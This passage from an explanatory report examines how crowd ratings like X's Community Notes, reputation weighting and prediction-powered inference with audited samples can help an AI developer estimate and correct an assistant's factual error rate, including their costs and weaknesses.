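Published notes are mostly accurate, but estimates vary. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) used a language model to check notes about health, and the model's judgment of correctness differed from the raters' for 14.0% of the notes they had found helpful. Some of those differences were probably the model's mistakes. However, two experts examined 89 notes that the model had marked as relevant but incorrect and found recurring faults, such as claims that the cited source didn't support or that misstated what it said. Raters of AI answers in the Search Arena study also rewarded citations that didn't support the claim.

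Coverage is much weaker. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, looked at 29,294 posts from early 2026 that users had questioned by asking Grok, X's AI assistant, whether they were true. Only 15.6% of the posts had received a note of any kind, and 3.3% had one on display. Grok judged about 9,300 of the posts false, and even if every displayed note had been on one of those, only about one in ten would have had one. (Grok makes mistakes too, so these posts weren't all false.)

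Grok rated as true about half of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts that users had questioned, but X's rules don't allow such notes to appear. An error-report button has the same limitation, because it gives other users no way to say that a disputed answer was right. A developer who collects only complaints may therefore want to ask some users to confirm or reject them.

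Notes also tend to arrive late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 15.3 hours between a post and its first helpful note, and an average of 65.7 hours. By about 15 hours, a post has typically reached 80% of its audience, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). Delay matters less for an AI assistant, because a recurring error keeps reaching new people until someone fixes it, so even a late fix helps.

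The shortage of raters is a more serious problem for an AI developer, and it seems to be getting worse at X. Contributors can now use AI to write notes, and *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submissions grew by a factor of 1.59 between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. These figures imply that the total number of ratings hardly changed.

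Laprevotte examined about 530,000 waiting notes that met all the main conditions except the helpfulness score. A third had good enough ratings, but too few. Laprevotte therefore proposes publishing a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures of support and opposition from both sides, as those of five notes that X published earlier. When Laprevotte replayed the ratings of 857,256 notes, this rule added 35,945 publications.

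X sometimes asks randomly chosen users to rate a note, which provides a check on the usual volunteers' ratings. Of these users' votes, 85.8% were positive for the added notes, compared with 90.8% for notes that X had published. Under the rule, an attack by a single established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%, but an attack by five accounts could get 17.7% of its targets published, up from 4.0%.

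### Reputation weights

Community Notes gives every rater equal influence once it has allowed for generosity and viewpoint. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, added a reputation weight, *s*ᵤ, that measures how closely a rater's votes follow the notes' estimated helpfulness:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *s*ᵤ × *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Someone who votes at random or purely by viewpoint gets a low weight. Goyal and colleagues tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. The version with reputation weights needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to get equally close to its own final score for a note. When the researchers added groups of attackers who all voted down good notes from the other side, reputation weights reduced the damage to the notes' scores by 8% to 39%.

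The researchers compared each version with its own later estimates, which makes the saving in ratings less impressive, because a version that settled quickly on the wrong score would have done well. They acknowledge this, and also ran simulations in which they knew each note's true quality. In the simulations, reputation weights cut the error by about 37% when half of the raters were bad, but by only about 6% when all were good.

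Reputations also take many votes to establish. When Goyal and colleagues split each rater's votes in half and estimated reliability from each half, the two estimates correlated at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 for people with 20 to 50. Someone who rates 1% of an assistant's answers would have to receive 2,000 answers to give even 20 ratings. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, people must submit ten ratings before their votes count. A similar rule for an AI assistant would exclude most of its users.

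A patient attacker can build a reputation by voting honestly and then use it on a few targets. A more serious problem is that reputation may reward agreement with the crowd. Goyal and colleagues argue that an expert who spots a flaw that others miss will gain reputation later, but that only happens if the crowd eventually agrees with the expert.

People may also change their votes to protect their reputations. In September 2022, X began basing the right to write notes on how often a person's ratings matched the final verdicts. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that the share of raters on the majority side of the viewpoint scale then rose from 58.4% to 63.1%. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

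Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret the fall in the correlation as minority raters conforming to the majority. That is plausible, but people could also have been voting in a less partisan way, which would be an improvement. X also revised its rating form that October. The researchers propose giving more weight to people whose ratings are predictable after allowing for their viewpoint and generosity, even if they often disagree with the majority. This removes some of the pressure to conform, but it can also give more weight to people who are predictably wrong.

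An AI developer can avoid much of the problem by raising users' reputation, and so their influence, only when a checker confirms their reports. Users then get no reward for guessing what others will say.

### Correction with an audited sample

A developer who wants to know the overall error rate can let a model estimate it from feedback and then measure how far off the model is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. The developer needs a predictor that gives every answer a probability of containing an error, perhaps using votes, complaints and the text itself. The developer also needs an audited sample. The estimate is:

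corrected error rate = average prediction for all answers + (true error rate in the audited sample − average prediction for the audited sample)

Suppose the predictor estimates an error rate of 3.0% over all answers. On 2,000 audited answers it estimates 3.1%, but the checkers find errors in 5.6%. Its estimate for the audited answers is 2.5 points too low, so the corrected estimate for all answers is 3.0 + 2.5 = 5.5%.

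This correction works even if the predictor is badly biased, because the audited sample reveals the bias. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the method gives valid margins of error without assumptions about how the predictor works, and demonstrated it on data from fields including astronomy, genomics and ecology. Fake votes can make the predictor less useful, but they can't systematically shift the corrected estimate if the audited answers are a random sample of all answers.

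The obvious question is why the developer shouldn't just use the 5.6%. The audited sample alone has a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, and a good predictor can narrow it. If *r* is the correlation between the predictions and the truth, then with the best use of the predictions and a very large number of unaudited answers:

equivalent number of audited answers = actual number / (1 − *r*²)

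A predictor with a correlation of 0.7 with actual errors would make 2,000 audited answers as informative as about 3,900. In the earlier invented example, a thumbs-down and a click on the "factually wrong" button each had a correlation of only 0.04 with actual errors, so using either one would add about as much information as auditing three or four more answers. Users left at least 97% of the errors unmarked, so their feedback could hardly improve the estimate. To save much auditing, the predictor would have to examine the answers themselves, for example by looking up their claims.

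A poor predictor can even make the original method less precise than an estimate from the audited sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the predictions. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) explains that the original method also requires a predictor that was not trained on the audited answers. If the developer has no other checked answers to train it on, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) offers a version that uses the audited sample for both training and estimation.

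The correction can't be more accurate than the audit. If the checkers miss one error in five, an error rate of 7% will look like 5.6%, and the developer can't detect the difference by collecting more user feedback. The developer also has to draw a new sample when the assistant or its users change, since the predictor's bias may change too.

### Costs and remaining faults

| Method | What it repairs | What it leaves | Main cost |
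|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging existing votes | Independent noise | Shared bias, skew and manipulation | Grouping answers that make the same claim |
| Reliability or reputation weights | Noise from careless raters and some crude attacks | Shared illusions, skew and patient attackers | Many ratings from each person |
| Agreement across opposed groups | Bias that divides the raters and one-sided campaigns | Errors that both sides share, and skew | Many ratings of each claim, from both sides |
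| Inviting random raters | Noise, most manipulation, and skew if enough people accept | Shared bias | About $0.90 per article for ten raters in the study by Allen and colleagues |
| Predictor with an audited sample | Bias, skew and manipulation in the overall error rate | Errors that the checkers miss | Skilled checking of each audited answer |

Reweighting responses by group, for example by language, can correct part of the skew in the first three methods, but only for groups in which some people respond.

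At the rate Allen and colleagues paid, crowds of ten could rate 2,000 answers for about $1,800. If professionals spent half an hour on each answer, the time the fact-checkers had for each article, auditing the same answers would take 1,000 hours, although checking a single date takes far less. A developer could cut costs by having a lay crowd or an AI model check every answer and professionals check a random subset, then using the professionals' verdicts to correct those of the crowd or model.

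However, audits find individual errors slowly. In the example, checking 2,000 random answers revealed 112 errors, while checking 2,000 reports from the hypothetical "factually wrong" button would reveal about 1,000.
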